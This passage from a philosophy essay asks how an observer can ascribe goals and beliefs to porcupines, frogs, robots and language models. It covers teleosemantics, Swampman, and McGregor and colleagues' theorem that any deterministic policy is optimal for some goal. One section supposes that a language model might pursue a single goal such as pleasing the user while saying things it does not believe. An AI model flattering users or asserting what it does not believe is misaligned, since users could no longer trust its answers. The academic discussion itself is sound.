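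The observer can't work out even the product without knowing how harm builds up during an infection. If harm grows in proportion to the number of encounters between the pathogen and the body's receptors before one of them recognises it, and each receptor recognises only one pathogen, the best number of receptors for a pathogen is proportional to the square root of its overall danger. Twice as many receptors for A as for B would then mean that A was four times as dangerous. If harm grows with the cube of the number of encounters, the best number of receptors is proportional to the fourth root of the danger, and the same ratio would mean that A was sixteen times as dangerous.

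Watching the system learn shows the observer how it responds to an event, in addition to how well its design suits its surroundings. In the example with two pathogens, one infection raised the expected share of A from a half to three quarters, so A went from equally likely as B to three times as likely. Under the square-root rule, the best ratio of A-receptors to B-receptors rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. This factor is the same however harmful the two pathogens are, as long as their harmfulness stays constant. So an observer who knows the rule can work out from the change in this ratio how the system's expectations changed, which she couldn't do by examining only the finished mix of receptors.

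### Information without belief

A third reply is that the quills do contain information about predators, but not a belief about them. Cummins gave the example of directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks, such as two lefts, a right and a blue station wagon. The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could work it out from them without a map or a drive. They still carry that information, because someone who follows them ends up at his door. Part of the information lies in the streets, though, since the same directions may lead to a bus depot if the station wagon has moved. Similarly, quills suit a world with predators, but nothing inside the porcupine states this.

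Another of his examples is a program for finding faults in circuits, which checks the capacitors only after it has verified that the power supply works. While it is checking capacitors, it carries the information that the power supply works, though it has stored no statement saying so. Similarly, if only a looming shape triggers the porcupine's quill-raising reflex, raised quills carry the information that something loomed, whether or not the porcupine can use that information for anything else.

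This seems right, but it concedes the objection. Cummins insists that such information needn't function like belief, even tacit belief. An observer who accepts his distinction can use a design's fit with its environment to learn what information the design carries, but would need other evidence to say what the creature believes.

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, tries to keep the word "belief". His definition concerns traits whose function is to bring about some result and which rely on certain circumstances to do so. An organism with such a trait tacitly believes that those circumstances hold, and tacitly desires the result, unless it also has a mechanism that triggers the trait only when the circumstances hold. In that case, its belief is explicit. Chandler doesn't discuss porcupines, but the definition seems to cover them. Fixed quills have the function of repelling attackers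 and rely on there being some, so a porcupine with fixed quills tacitly believes that there are attackers and tacitly desires to repel them. A porcupine that raises its quills only at a threat explicitly believes that a threat is present, even if it raises them by mere reflex.

The definition has some advantages. It excludes planets, which obey Kepler's laws but have no function that depends on them, so they don't count as believing those laws. It also fits a common way of talking about simple organisms. Chandler describes a fungus that strangles roundworms with a small loop when they rub against it, and is willing to say that the fungus wants to kill and eat them. This explains why the fungus has the behaviour, but not what triggers it on a given occasion.

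But saying what the loop is for already completes the explanation. Calling that function a desire also suggests that the fungus might pursue its meal another way if the loop failed, which nothing in the definition supports. For the porcupine, the definition makes two of the faulty steps true by stipulation. A philosopher can use "tacitly desires" in this sense, but then the claim that porcupines tacitly desire to repel attackers gives us no reason to expect them to act on that desire.

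### Ascribing only where prediction improves

Dennett's own remedy was probably the one he used against the lectern, which is to ascribe beliefs and goals only where doing so gives new predictions. Suppose an observer ascribes a belief in attackers to the hand-raised porcupine because it has quills. She can predict that it will still have quills tomorrow, but she already knew that. If she also predicts that it will keep away from strange animals, she will be wrong. But when a wild porcupine raises its quills at a dog, she can use the ascription to predict something new, that the porcupine will keep them up while the dog stays close and lower them some time after it leaves.

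The test needs care, because quills can improve predictions about an animal without any appeal to its beliefs. An observer who finds quills on an unfamiliar animal may guess that it can also turn them towards an attacker, since both traits would have helped its ancestors. The guess would often be right, but it rests on which traits selection tends to produce together, so it would be just as good if the animal had no beliefs.

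The test also permits ascribing beliefs and desires to many things, including trees and lightning. Dennett recommended planting apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring" in places with late storms, and he repeated an electrician's advice that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. Both pieces of advice work, but they are useful mainly to people who don't know the botany or the physics, so whether an ascription improves prediction depends on what else the predictor could have used. For the quill-raising reflex, "it raises its quills when something looms" predicts as much as "it believes that it is in danger" and assumes less. Applying the test properly requires choosing a rival description and a measure of predictive gain. The test can then show that ascribing a belief was useful, but the observer still has to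 find out which belief to try, which the notional world was supposed to identify.

### How much of fit survives

The replies that save the method mainly add facts about how the creature works inside. For example, two animals may be equally protected against the same disease, one because it was born resistant and the other because it has had the disease before. *Theoretical analysis of the evolution of immune memory* suggests when each arrangement is likely to evolve. Inborn resistance may take fewer resources against a few pathogens that don't change. Immune memory is most useful where pathogens differ from one generation to the next but stay the same long enough for an animal to meet them twice. An observer who asked only how well the two animals suited their present surroundings would find no difference, even though only the second would have been in a different state if it had lived somewhere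 else.

Dennett's account of the improved thermostat already contained this idea. He wrote that the constraint between such a device and its surroundings runs both ways. If the device is held in one state, it will work properly only in a very specific environment, but if it is free to change and is moved to a new environment, it will change to a state that works there. Quills satisfy only the first half of this, because they work only where there are attackers but stay the same when the attackers are gone.

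A porcupine that raises and lowers its quills satisfies both halves, at least in a small way, and here fit again helps to identify its states' content. Suppose it can't feed while its quills are up. Raised quills are then better where a predator is close, and lowered quills are better everywhere else. The difference between these two sets of worlds gives a reasonable content for the state that raises the quills, roughly "a predator is close". So the zoologist can still ask which worlds suit the porcupine, provided she asks about each of its states separately. But she must first find out what states it has and what moves it from one to another. She can't learn these facts about its organisation by asking where an animal with quills would do well.

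She would also still have to assume that the porcupine is trying to stay alive and fed. How it responds to a threat can help her test more specific goals. If it keeps turning its back to a circling dog, it is adjusting its behavior to keep the dog off, which she could not learn from its quills alone. Repelling the dog might be a goal in itself or only a means to safety. She could test this by leaving a tree within easy reach. If the porcupine aimed above all to repel attackers, it would stay and keep its quills toward the dog, but if it wanted to be safe, it would probably climb.

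## Does a system's origin settle what it aims at?

Nothing in the light-seeking robot's wiring showed whether it was looking for a charger or a shredder, but its maker's records might. Suppose a recycling firm had tested hundreds of designs and kept the one that scrapped itself most reliably. Most people would then say that the robot was looking for the shredder. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that apply this reasoning to minds, holding that what a state represents depends on why evolution, learning or some similar process favoured states of that kind.

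### Functions and mistakes

The theories rest on a historical account of what a trait is for. The philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is roughly that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping helped those ancestors reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has this function because its ancestry has not changed.

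The definition has to mention selection. Larry Wright had proposed a simpler one, that a thing's function is whatever result explains why the thing is there, but he accepted a counterexample recorded in an older edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but letting the current through is hardly the grip's function.

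Functions help a theory of content account for mistakes. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a state represented whatever causes it, hers would represent "a cat or a small fox", and she couldn't be wrong. But if the state's function is to respond to cats, its response to the fox is a mistake.

### Bacteria and the bar magnet

Fred Dretske's version begins with what a state *indicates*. In his sense, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings without one. If squirrels started ringing doorbells because people had begun making them out of nuts, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Because a state can't indicate something that isn't so, Dretske said that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, a function it may fail to perform.

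Some marine bacteria that avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have given a false reading, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Selection favoured bacteria that reached the mud, but those bacteria reached it by following the field, so their history supports both descriptions.

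Dretske responded by requiring learning. A dog may learn that a rustling bag means food, then that a certain cupboard does, then a certain word. If it can keep learning new signs, its state can't represent any fixed list of them, and the only thing they have in common is food. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every dog's list is finite. The requirement also seems to imply that perceptual systems that work from birth can't make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content.

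### Fly, food or small dark thing?

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. A state in its visual system triggers this response, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents.

Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at how other mechanisms use it. In her simplest example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive. In the past, diving in response to the splash helped beavers survive only when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash represents danger. This holds even if most splashes are false alarms, provided that enough past ones were not. In the frog, the mechanism that controls the tongue uses the state. Snapping helped ancestral frogs when there was something nourishing in front of them, so the state represents food. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan rejects "little black speck"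 as the content, because being a black speck plays no direct part in how snapping helps frogs survive and reproduce.

Neander works out what the state represents by looking at what caused it. She argued that selection can favour a mechanism only for sensitivities it had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Frogs' eyes do respond to things that are small, dark and moving, and selection favoured this response because such things were often edible. So the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. Light falling on the retina also causes the state, but Neander argued that the state doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object.

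The candidates disagree about when a frog has made a mistake.

| What sets off the tongue | "Food" | "Fly" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A rolling lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, if the frog has brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Better evidence about frogs' ancestors wouldn't settle whether a frog's reflex aims at small moving things or at food. If we had a complete record of what each ancestor saw and swallowed, and how many young it had, we could work out that the reflex would not have spread if small moving things had been poisonous, or if the edible things had been large and pale. Both facts help explain why frogs have the reflex, and they concern different links in one causal chain.

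Millikan warns against confusing gaps in our evidence about selection with indeterminacy in the selection itself, but she accepts that there is some indeterminacy in the frog's case. In her view, it is probably impossible to say in a principled way whether the content is a fly, nutrition or certain protein molecules. She adds that selection pressures can conflict. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a perceptual state under similar pressures could have ambiguous content. But she thinks such problems stay local, so uncertainty about what the frog's tongue reflex is for doesn't spread to its other organs. For Dennett, uncertainty can spread through the whole interpretation, because what we say about one belief depends on what we say about many others.

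Millikan's method has another difficulty. Snapping didn't help a frog when the fly carried a disease or a crow stood nearby, so perhaps the state represents "healthy food, with no crow about". She replies that the frog's visual system receives no information that specific. This may not be enough, because if most flies are healthy and crows are rare, a small moving shadow is a fairly good sign of healthy food with no crow about, much as it is a good sign of food.

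The choice between food and small dark things may depend on what we want to explain. Neander's answer, small dark things, suits someone studying which visible features frogs' brains pick out. Someone explaining why frogs have the reflex needs to mention food. A historical theory was supposed to identify a content that doesn't depend on the interpreter's interests, and for the frog it hasn't quite done so.

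### What selection favours and what an animal wants

In Paul Pietroski's story about desires, the kimu are imaginary animals that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

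Pietroski thought it obvious that the kimu want to see red. They may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. On Millikan's theory, however, the state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made climbing useful. Pietroski proposed planting a red flag among snorf, and expected the kimu to join them eagerly. Millikan can reply that the flag makes the kimu mistake the place for a safe one, which weakens the test. A better test would let the kimu watch snorf eat their companions beside the flag. If they learned to stay away from red things near snorf, they could plausibly be aiming at safety. If they kept coming, it would be very hard to argue that they were trying to avoid snorf.

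According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most work in teleosemantics concerns states like beliefs. David Papineau instead starts from desires. On his account, a desire is for the effect that caused it to be favoured, either by natural selection over generations or by reward within one lifetime. This works fairly well for hunger but less well for John's desire to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia, since nobody's ancestors benefited from doing that. Papineau could reply that the ideas of burying, phones and magnolias get their content from simpler beliefs and desires, and that people can then combine them freely. But even hunger is difficult to account for, because it has a chain of useful effects, from eating to the uptake of nutrients and eventually to offspring. Papineau picks an early effect in the chain as what the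 desire is for, and critics doubt that his rule for picking it always gives one answer.

A designer's purpose may differ both from what selection favoured and from what the system pursues. Suppose a warehouse owner trains a dog to bark at strangers by rewarding it with biscuits. The owner wants fewer burglaries, but the dog developed the habit because barking earned it biscuits. It may now be trying to get a biscuit, or it may want the stranger to leave. A burglar could test this by throwing it a biscuit. If the dog eats the biscuit and keeps barking until he leaves, it probably wants him gone. The dog's history, including the owner's plans and the training record, is good grounds for a first guess about its goal, but would not have shown how the dog would respond to the burglar's biscuit. Trained machines can likewise pursue goals that nobody intended.

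Millikan points out that nature represents no purposes and does nothing that resembles reasoning, so the function that natural selection gives a trait is not a goal that somebody had for the animal. It need not be the animal's own goal either. A porcupine's quills can protect it without the porcupine aiming at protection. Millikan likewise describes the tortoise, whose shell has long protected it, as built in a smart way without being smart.

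### A man with no history

If content comes from history, something without a history should have no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and, by chance, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues Davidson's work. But selection didn't shape him, and he has learned nothing. On a strict historical theory, his heart isn't for pumping blood and he doesn't want anything, even when he reaches for a cup of coffee.

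Dennett refused to take such cases seriously. In a passage Millikan quotes, he compares them to asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment that magnets have. He says physicists who found such an object would have much more important things to worry about than what to call it.

Millikan agrees and adds an argument about prediction. Suppose the marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We should expect the hidden part to look like the rest of Stockholm only if we think somebody drew a map. Similarly, she argues, a few sensible actions by a creature give us reason to expect more only if we think selection designed it to act sensibly. She concludes that the intentional stance depends on the design stance.

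This is good advice for an onlooker who meets a stranger, but it doesn't show that Swampman has no aims. The story tells us something an onlooker couldn't learn, which is that he has the same brain as Davidson. He will therefore do what Davidson would have done, so we can predict that he will take an umbrella when it rains, and we don't need a history to justify that prediction.

A defender of teleosemantics can also accept that Swampman has no beliefs or desires and deny that this is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that teleological theories usually aim to describe the real nature of mental states, and that being able to recognise such states doesn't make us experts on what they are, just as people could recognise water without being experts on its chemistry. On this reply, Swampman resembles a thinker in the way that XYZ, an imagined liquid that seems like water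 but has a different chemical makeup, resembles water. The drawback is that we would no longer need to know about beliefs and desires to predict behaviour, since Davidson would have them and Swampman wouldn't, yet the two would act alike. If having a goal depends only on present dispositions, then Swampman has goals as soon as he comes into existence.

Some theories require much less history. Nicholas Shea argues that a system's outputs can gain functions by helping that system survive, as well as through natural selection and learning. Swampman could then acquire aims within days, because his habits of eating and looking both ways would keep him alive. This is more believable, but it is still odd that he would reach for toast in the same way on his first day and a few days later, yet want it only the second time.

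Some judgements about Swampman do seem to require a history. If Davidson was short-sighted, so is Swampman, but no process ever favoured Swampman's eyes for seeing clearly. We can say only that they are worse than most people's, or worse than he would like, and not that something is wrong with them. So a theory of what can go wrong with a system may have to refer to its past, even if a theory of what the system is trying to do does not.

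### Language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. Unlike Swampman, a language model has a well-documented history. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal settings to reduce its prediction errors. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that this is enough like natural selection to meet the teleosemantic condition on representation. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and these adjustments are not, because natural selection and training both create a distinction between working properly and failing.

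They take four more conditions from other theories. Internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. Much of their evidence comes from a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

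A probe might find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal activity as if a piece on the board had changed colour, and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model represents the board. They also report evidence that it chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, which may make its behaviour look less like reasoning.

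The frog's problem applies here too, because training rewarded only the prediction of moves. The model's state might represent the board, or just which moves usually come next. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar worry by saying that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. That is plausible, and the altered boards support it better than the training history does. Training gave the model its current settings because they produced low error, but this doesn't show that the model wants to predict well.

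Goldstein and Levinstein accept that to have beliefs and desires, a system needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. This holds whether we judge the system by its behaviour, as Dennett does, or by the role of its internal representations, as Fodor does. The most favourable evidence comes from agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors and web browsers. A coding agent can break a large task into smaller ones, run tests and change its plan when something fails.

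A user sets the agent's goal, and the agent starts each session with no memory of the last, but neither fact seems a very strong reason to doubt that it has goals. An employee can pursue a target that her manager chose, and a man with amnesia can still want to eat. A more serious reason for doubt is that an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from its instructions and different stages of training, with nothing to unify them.

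Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious objection. A small change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the model pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest testing whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same when the prompt changes. For now, they regard the case for representation as strong and the question of beliefs and desires as open. They expect that question to be easier to settle under views like Fodor's, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model.

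They also sketch two replies to the objection. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Either could be true, but if a model can contradict itself and still be pleasing the user, we need to know what behavior would be evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

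## Can every behaviour be described as pursuing some goal?

We can't tell from a language model's replies alone that it isn't trying to please the user, because we would also need to know what it believes would please him. If it insulted him, an observer could always say it believed he enjoys insults. *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that, for a very large class of systems, an observer who is free to choose both the goal and the beliefs can always describe the system's behaviour as pursuing a goal.

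### Policies and teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues describe a system only by its inputs and outputs. At each step it produces one of a finite set of actions and receives one of a finite set of inputs. Its *policy* is a rule that gives its actions, or their probabilities, for each history of inputs. The light-seeking robot's inputs might be the direction in which the light is brightest, and its actions might be turning left, turning right and driving forward. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives. Nobody knows that much about a real animal or robot, but the assumption ensures that any remaining ambiguity isn't due to a lack of data about behaviour.

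A *teleo-environment* is a model environment that takes in the system's actions and returns inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The system never receives this signal. The goal ascribed to the system is to make success occur at least once, so succeeding again or succeeding earlier makes no difference.

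A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success there. If a system's policy is optimal in this sense, the observer may ascribe to the system the belief that the world works as the teleo-environment does, and the goal of producing the teleo-environment's success signal. McGregor and colleagues call such an ascription permissible, meaning only that it is consistent with the system's behaviour. Many different ascriptions may be permissible for one system.

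Suppose the model environment is an empty room with a lamp that goes out after twenty steps, and the robot succeeds if it touches the lamp while it is lit. If the robot can always get there in time by driving straight at the light, an observer may say that it wants to touch the lamp. If a glass screen with a gap at one side stood in front of the lamp, the robot would push against the glass until the light went out, although going round would work better. The observer therefore may not say that the robot wants to touch the lamp and knows about the screen, which shows that behaviour can rule out a particular combination of goal and belief.

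But a robot pushing against a real screen is still optimal for a model room without one, and an observer can say that it believes the way is clear. The model environment need not resemble the real one, which McGregor and colleagues leave out of their framework. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates why a theory of belief needs this freedom with the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which would make sense if the map were correct.

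A teleo-environment combines a goal with beliefs, and there is no general way to separate them. The robot that believes in a charger and wants to be charged succeeds by reaching the lamp, and so does the robot that believes in a shredder and wants to be destroyed. If the two model rooms also send the robot's light sensor the same readings, they are the same teleo-environment. The framework then can't represent the difference between the two descriptions, so it doesn't help an observer choose between them.

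### A goal for every deterministic policy

A policy is *deterministic* if the system always responds to the same history of inputs with the same action. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), a companion paper containing the proofs, shows that every deterministic policy is *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment, meaning that any other policy would have a lower chance of success there. An observer who ascribes that teleo-environment to the system and assumes that the system is rational can predict everything it will do.

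The proof constructs the teleo-environment from the policy itself. Take any deterministic policy, however pointless, and let there be two possible inputs, heads and tails, which the model environment produces by tossing a fair coin at each step. As long as the system has always acted as the policy prescribes, each step brings success with probability 1/2. After one departure, success is impossible for ever. (The published proof uses 3/4 instead of 1/2, but any probability strictly between 0 and 1 works.)

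A system that follows the policy gets a new chance to succeed at every step. The probability that it has failed every time halves with each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Because the action and the success signal come out together at each step, a departure from the policy can affect only later steps. A system that first departs at the third step has therefore had three chances, and it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8.

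| What the system does | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy throughout | 1 |
| Departs at the first step | 1/2 |
| Departs at the third step | 7/8 |
| Departs at the third step, but only after two heads | 31/32 |

The last row shows why the coin is needed. Two heads come up a quarter of the time, and the departure then lowers the chance of success by 1/8, so the total loss is 1/32. If the coin always landed tails, a policy that departed only after two heads would lose nothing, and the original policy would no longer be the only optimal one. For a similar reason, each step's success must be uncertain. If the first step were sure to bring success, any later actions would be equally good.

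Dennett's lectern is a simple example of this. Suppose it can either stay put or move, and it stays put whatever happens. The construction gives a teleo-environment in which the lectern has a chance of success at every step until it moves, and none after that. Dennett had to invent a belief about the centre of the civilised world to explain why the lectern stays put, whereas the theorem gives a suitable belief and goal for anything deterministic, even a chess program that resigns on its first move.

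A policy that involves chance, however, can't be the only best policy, though it can be one of several. Suppose a system tosses a coin at some step to choose between two actions. Its probability of success is the average of its probabilities if it always took the first action and if it always took the second. At least one of these must be as high as the average, so always taking that action is at least as good as tossing the coin. In what McGregor and colleagues call the *doom* environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore describe any system as believing its situation is hopeless and acting accordingly.

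### Why optimality doesn't pick out agents

The theorem shows that we can't recognise agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. A person or a chess engine would pass, but so would a lectern, even if the test required its behaviour to be uniquely optimal. Requiring unique optimality only separates deterministic systems from the rest, and determinism doesn't identify agents, since a vending machine is more deterministic than the person using it.

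Requiring a uniquely optimal policy would also exclude many ordinary goals. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment makes a policy uniquely optimal, a system following that policy can never know that it has succeeded. A woman who wants to catch the 9.15 train can read a newspaper or stare out of the window once she is on it. Both serve her goal equally well, so the goal doesn't determine a unique policy. Yet it explains her morning much better than a teleo-environment in which any wrong step would have meant failure.

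The 2024 paper describes the result as a challenge that any behavioural test for agency has to overcome. The 2025 paper goes further and questions whether such tests can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. The first description seems fairer, because the theorem lets the observer choose any teleo-environment, however contrived. A test that restricted the choice or penalised contrived options might still work, for instance by comparing how well rival descriptions predict the system's behaviour.

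McCarthy's comparison of interpretation with code-breaking already depended on such a restriction. A long coded text has few rival solutions only because the code-breaker looks for a key much shorter than the text. If the key can be as long as the text, it can turn the text into any message of the same length. The teleo-environment in the proof is a key of this kind, because it contains the whole policy. An observer has to know what the lectern will do before she can write down the goal and beliefs that explain it. Saying that a stone wants to be as low as possible had the same problem.

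Decision theorists have proved results that look similar, called *representation theorems*. These show that if a person's preferences among options are orderly enough, they match a ranking by expected value. This description isn't unique either, but in the classical cases the alternatives differ only in fairly simple ways, much as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour rather than preferences, and the teleo-environments that fit one policy may have little in common.

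### Who decides what counts as an action

The framework may seem to give an observer no reason to treat a porcupine's quills as a sign of any belief. A policy covers only a system's outputs, and a porcupine doesn't choose at each step whether to have quills. The quills therefore belong to its environment, where they affect what happens when a dog bites.

This answer comes from how the observer sets up the model. She could instead have listed "has quills" and "has no quills" as two possible outputs, and recorded that the porcupine produces the first at every step. That is a deterministic policy, so by the theorem there would be a teleo-environment in which having quills at every step is the only way to be sure of eventual success. The mathematics doesn't rule this out. She has to decide beforehand which features of an animal are things it does, and her reasons for leaving out the quills will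 be those given earlier, such as that they don't vary with the circumstances.

### Beliefs that assume failure so far

People's beliefs change as they learn things, and an ascription that suited a system at noon may not suit it at one o'clock. McGregor and colleagues show how to revise the ascription step by step so that it stays permissible. The revision resembles ordinary updating by Bayes' rule, with one difference. The observer updates the ascribed beliefs on the system's latest action and input, and also on the assumption that it has not succeeded yet. They call this *value-laden filtering*. ("Filtering" is the usual term for keeping track of a changing situation by repeated Bayesian updating.)

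The system plans entirely for the case in which it hasn't yet succeeded, even though it doesn't receive the success signal and may already have succeeded. It can do this because nothing it does after succeeding matters to its goal.

McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with two environments, X and Y. On the first step, the system either succeeds and enters X or fails and enters Y, and it can't tell which has happened. It then needs to take action A to succeed again in X, or action B to succeed for the first time in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so it should always take B, even if it enters X nine times out of ten.

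Suppose a man applying for a permit thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the office accepts only emailed forms and a 10 percent chance that it accepts only paper ones. He emails his form and, like every applicant, hears nothing back, so his estimate doesn't change. He has time to send one more copy. Emailing again would leave the chance that the office accepts at least one copy at 90 percent, while posting a copy would raise it to 100 percent. So he posts one, although he thinks the office will probably throw it away.

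An observer might start to describe him only at this point. He has learned nothing since sending the email, so ordinary updating leaves him 90 percent confident that the office wants email. If she combines that belief with the goal of getting at least one copy accepted from now on, he should email again, and she can't explain why he posts the form. Under value-laden filtering, she assumes that the first copy failed. It could have failed only if the office wanted paper, so she ascribes to him certainty that it wants paper, which makes posting the form his best option.

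This is a strange description of him, and the framework also permits a more natural one. The observer can replace the original teleo-environment with one in which success can occur at most once. Every policy keeps the same probability of success, because successes after the first never counted. Ordinary updating now works. He is 90 percent confident that his form is already in, which would leave nothing to gain, and 10 percent confident that it isn't and that the office wants paper, so posting is again the best choice. McGregor and colleagues prove that this replacement is always available for an optimal policy when there are no restrictions on which policies a system might have.

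Two observers could therefore agree about everything the man will do but disagree about whether he is 10 percent or 100 percent confident that the office wants paper. Most of us would choose 10 percent, partly because he could tell us what he thought when he sent the email. If a system couldn't tell us anything, we would need some other reason for that choice.

### Interpreting internal states

An observer who can inspect a system's internal workings has more evidence to use. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when a machine's internal states can count as beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of decision-making under uncertainty. It has a hidden state that changes over time, inputs that give partial evidence about that state, and rewards for taking certain actions in certain states.

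Their observer assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. Her assignment must meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the new state's belief must be what Bayes' rule gives for the old state's belief and that input. And the machine's output in each state must be the optimal action for that state's belief.

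One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The observer interprets the number as the machine's probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. The machine produces one action when the number is below about 0.12 and another when it is higher, which matches the known solution to a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine counts as certain that the hidden state is 2. It produces the first action. In Sondik's problem, this action leaves the hidden state equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the machine then receives an input that has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is

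(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's update rule does move the number from 0 to 1/4. If it had moved the number to 1/3 instead, this interpretation would have failed, even if the machine's next action had been the same.

Looking inside a system therefore rules out some goals and beliefs that we could attribute to it from behaviour alone. As with teleo-environments, the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with earlier work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience. That work derives a system's model of the world from its actual surroundings, so the two can't differ. A drawback of Biehl and Virgo's own conditions is that they require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes people and animals that update only roughly.

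The conditions also allow contrived interpretations. For any deterministic machine, an observer can define the hidden state as an exact copy of the machine's internal state that responds to inputs in the same way. The observer can then set the reward to 1 for whatever action the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other. Under this interpretation, the machine counts as always certain of the hidden state, always right according to the model, and always choosing the best action. Both conditions hold, but the observer has only redescribed the mechanism in terms of belief and reward. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents (2025)* makes the general point that the observer, not the system, chooses how to map internal states to beliefs.

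### Limited systems and better ascriptions

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank ascriptions. An observer can use it to identify which teleo-environments are consistent with a policy, but not which are more natural or useful. This omits a central part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does.

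The framework also can't represent the form of a belief. To adapt an example from McGregor and colleagues, a child may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, though both are true in exactly the same circumstances. A teleo-environment with seven biscuits in the jar would represent both beliefs or neither. This matters for prediction because the child will answer a question about the first much faster than one about the second, and may get the second wrong.

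They suspect that an observer may be able to rank ascriptions using *bounded rationality*, the study of how well agents can do with limited memory and computing power. In their version, the observer compares the system only with policies that share its limits. A chess program that overlooks a forced win twelve moves deep isn't optimal for winning, but it may be the best of the programs that look only six moves ahead. The observer can then say that the program is trying to win, without needing a teleo-environment in which overlooking that win was the right thing to do.

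With such limits, a policy that involves chance can be uniquely optimal. In a version of a well-known puzzle, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to turn off at the second one, but he has no memory and can't tell whether he has passed any. He can only choose a fixed probability *p* of driving on at each exit. He succeeds if he drives on once and then turns off, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is greatest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only best policy for a driver without memory.

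However, the step-by-step revision of beliefs fails in this case. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the revised teleo-environment requires him to turn off now. His coin gives him a 50 percent chance of doing so, and a forgetful driver who turned off at 90 percent of exits would do better. So the policy that was best for the whole journey is not the best for the rest of it. McGregor and colleagues prove that the revision does work for any set of policies that allows switching. In such a set, if a system follows one policy until a particular history has occurred and then continues with another, the combination is also in the set. Limits on memory usually rule out switching, because a system needs memory to know when to switch.

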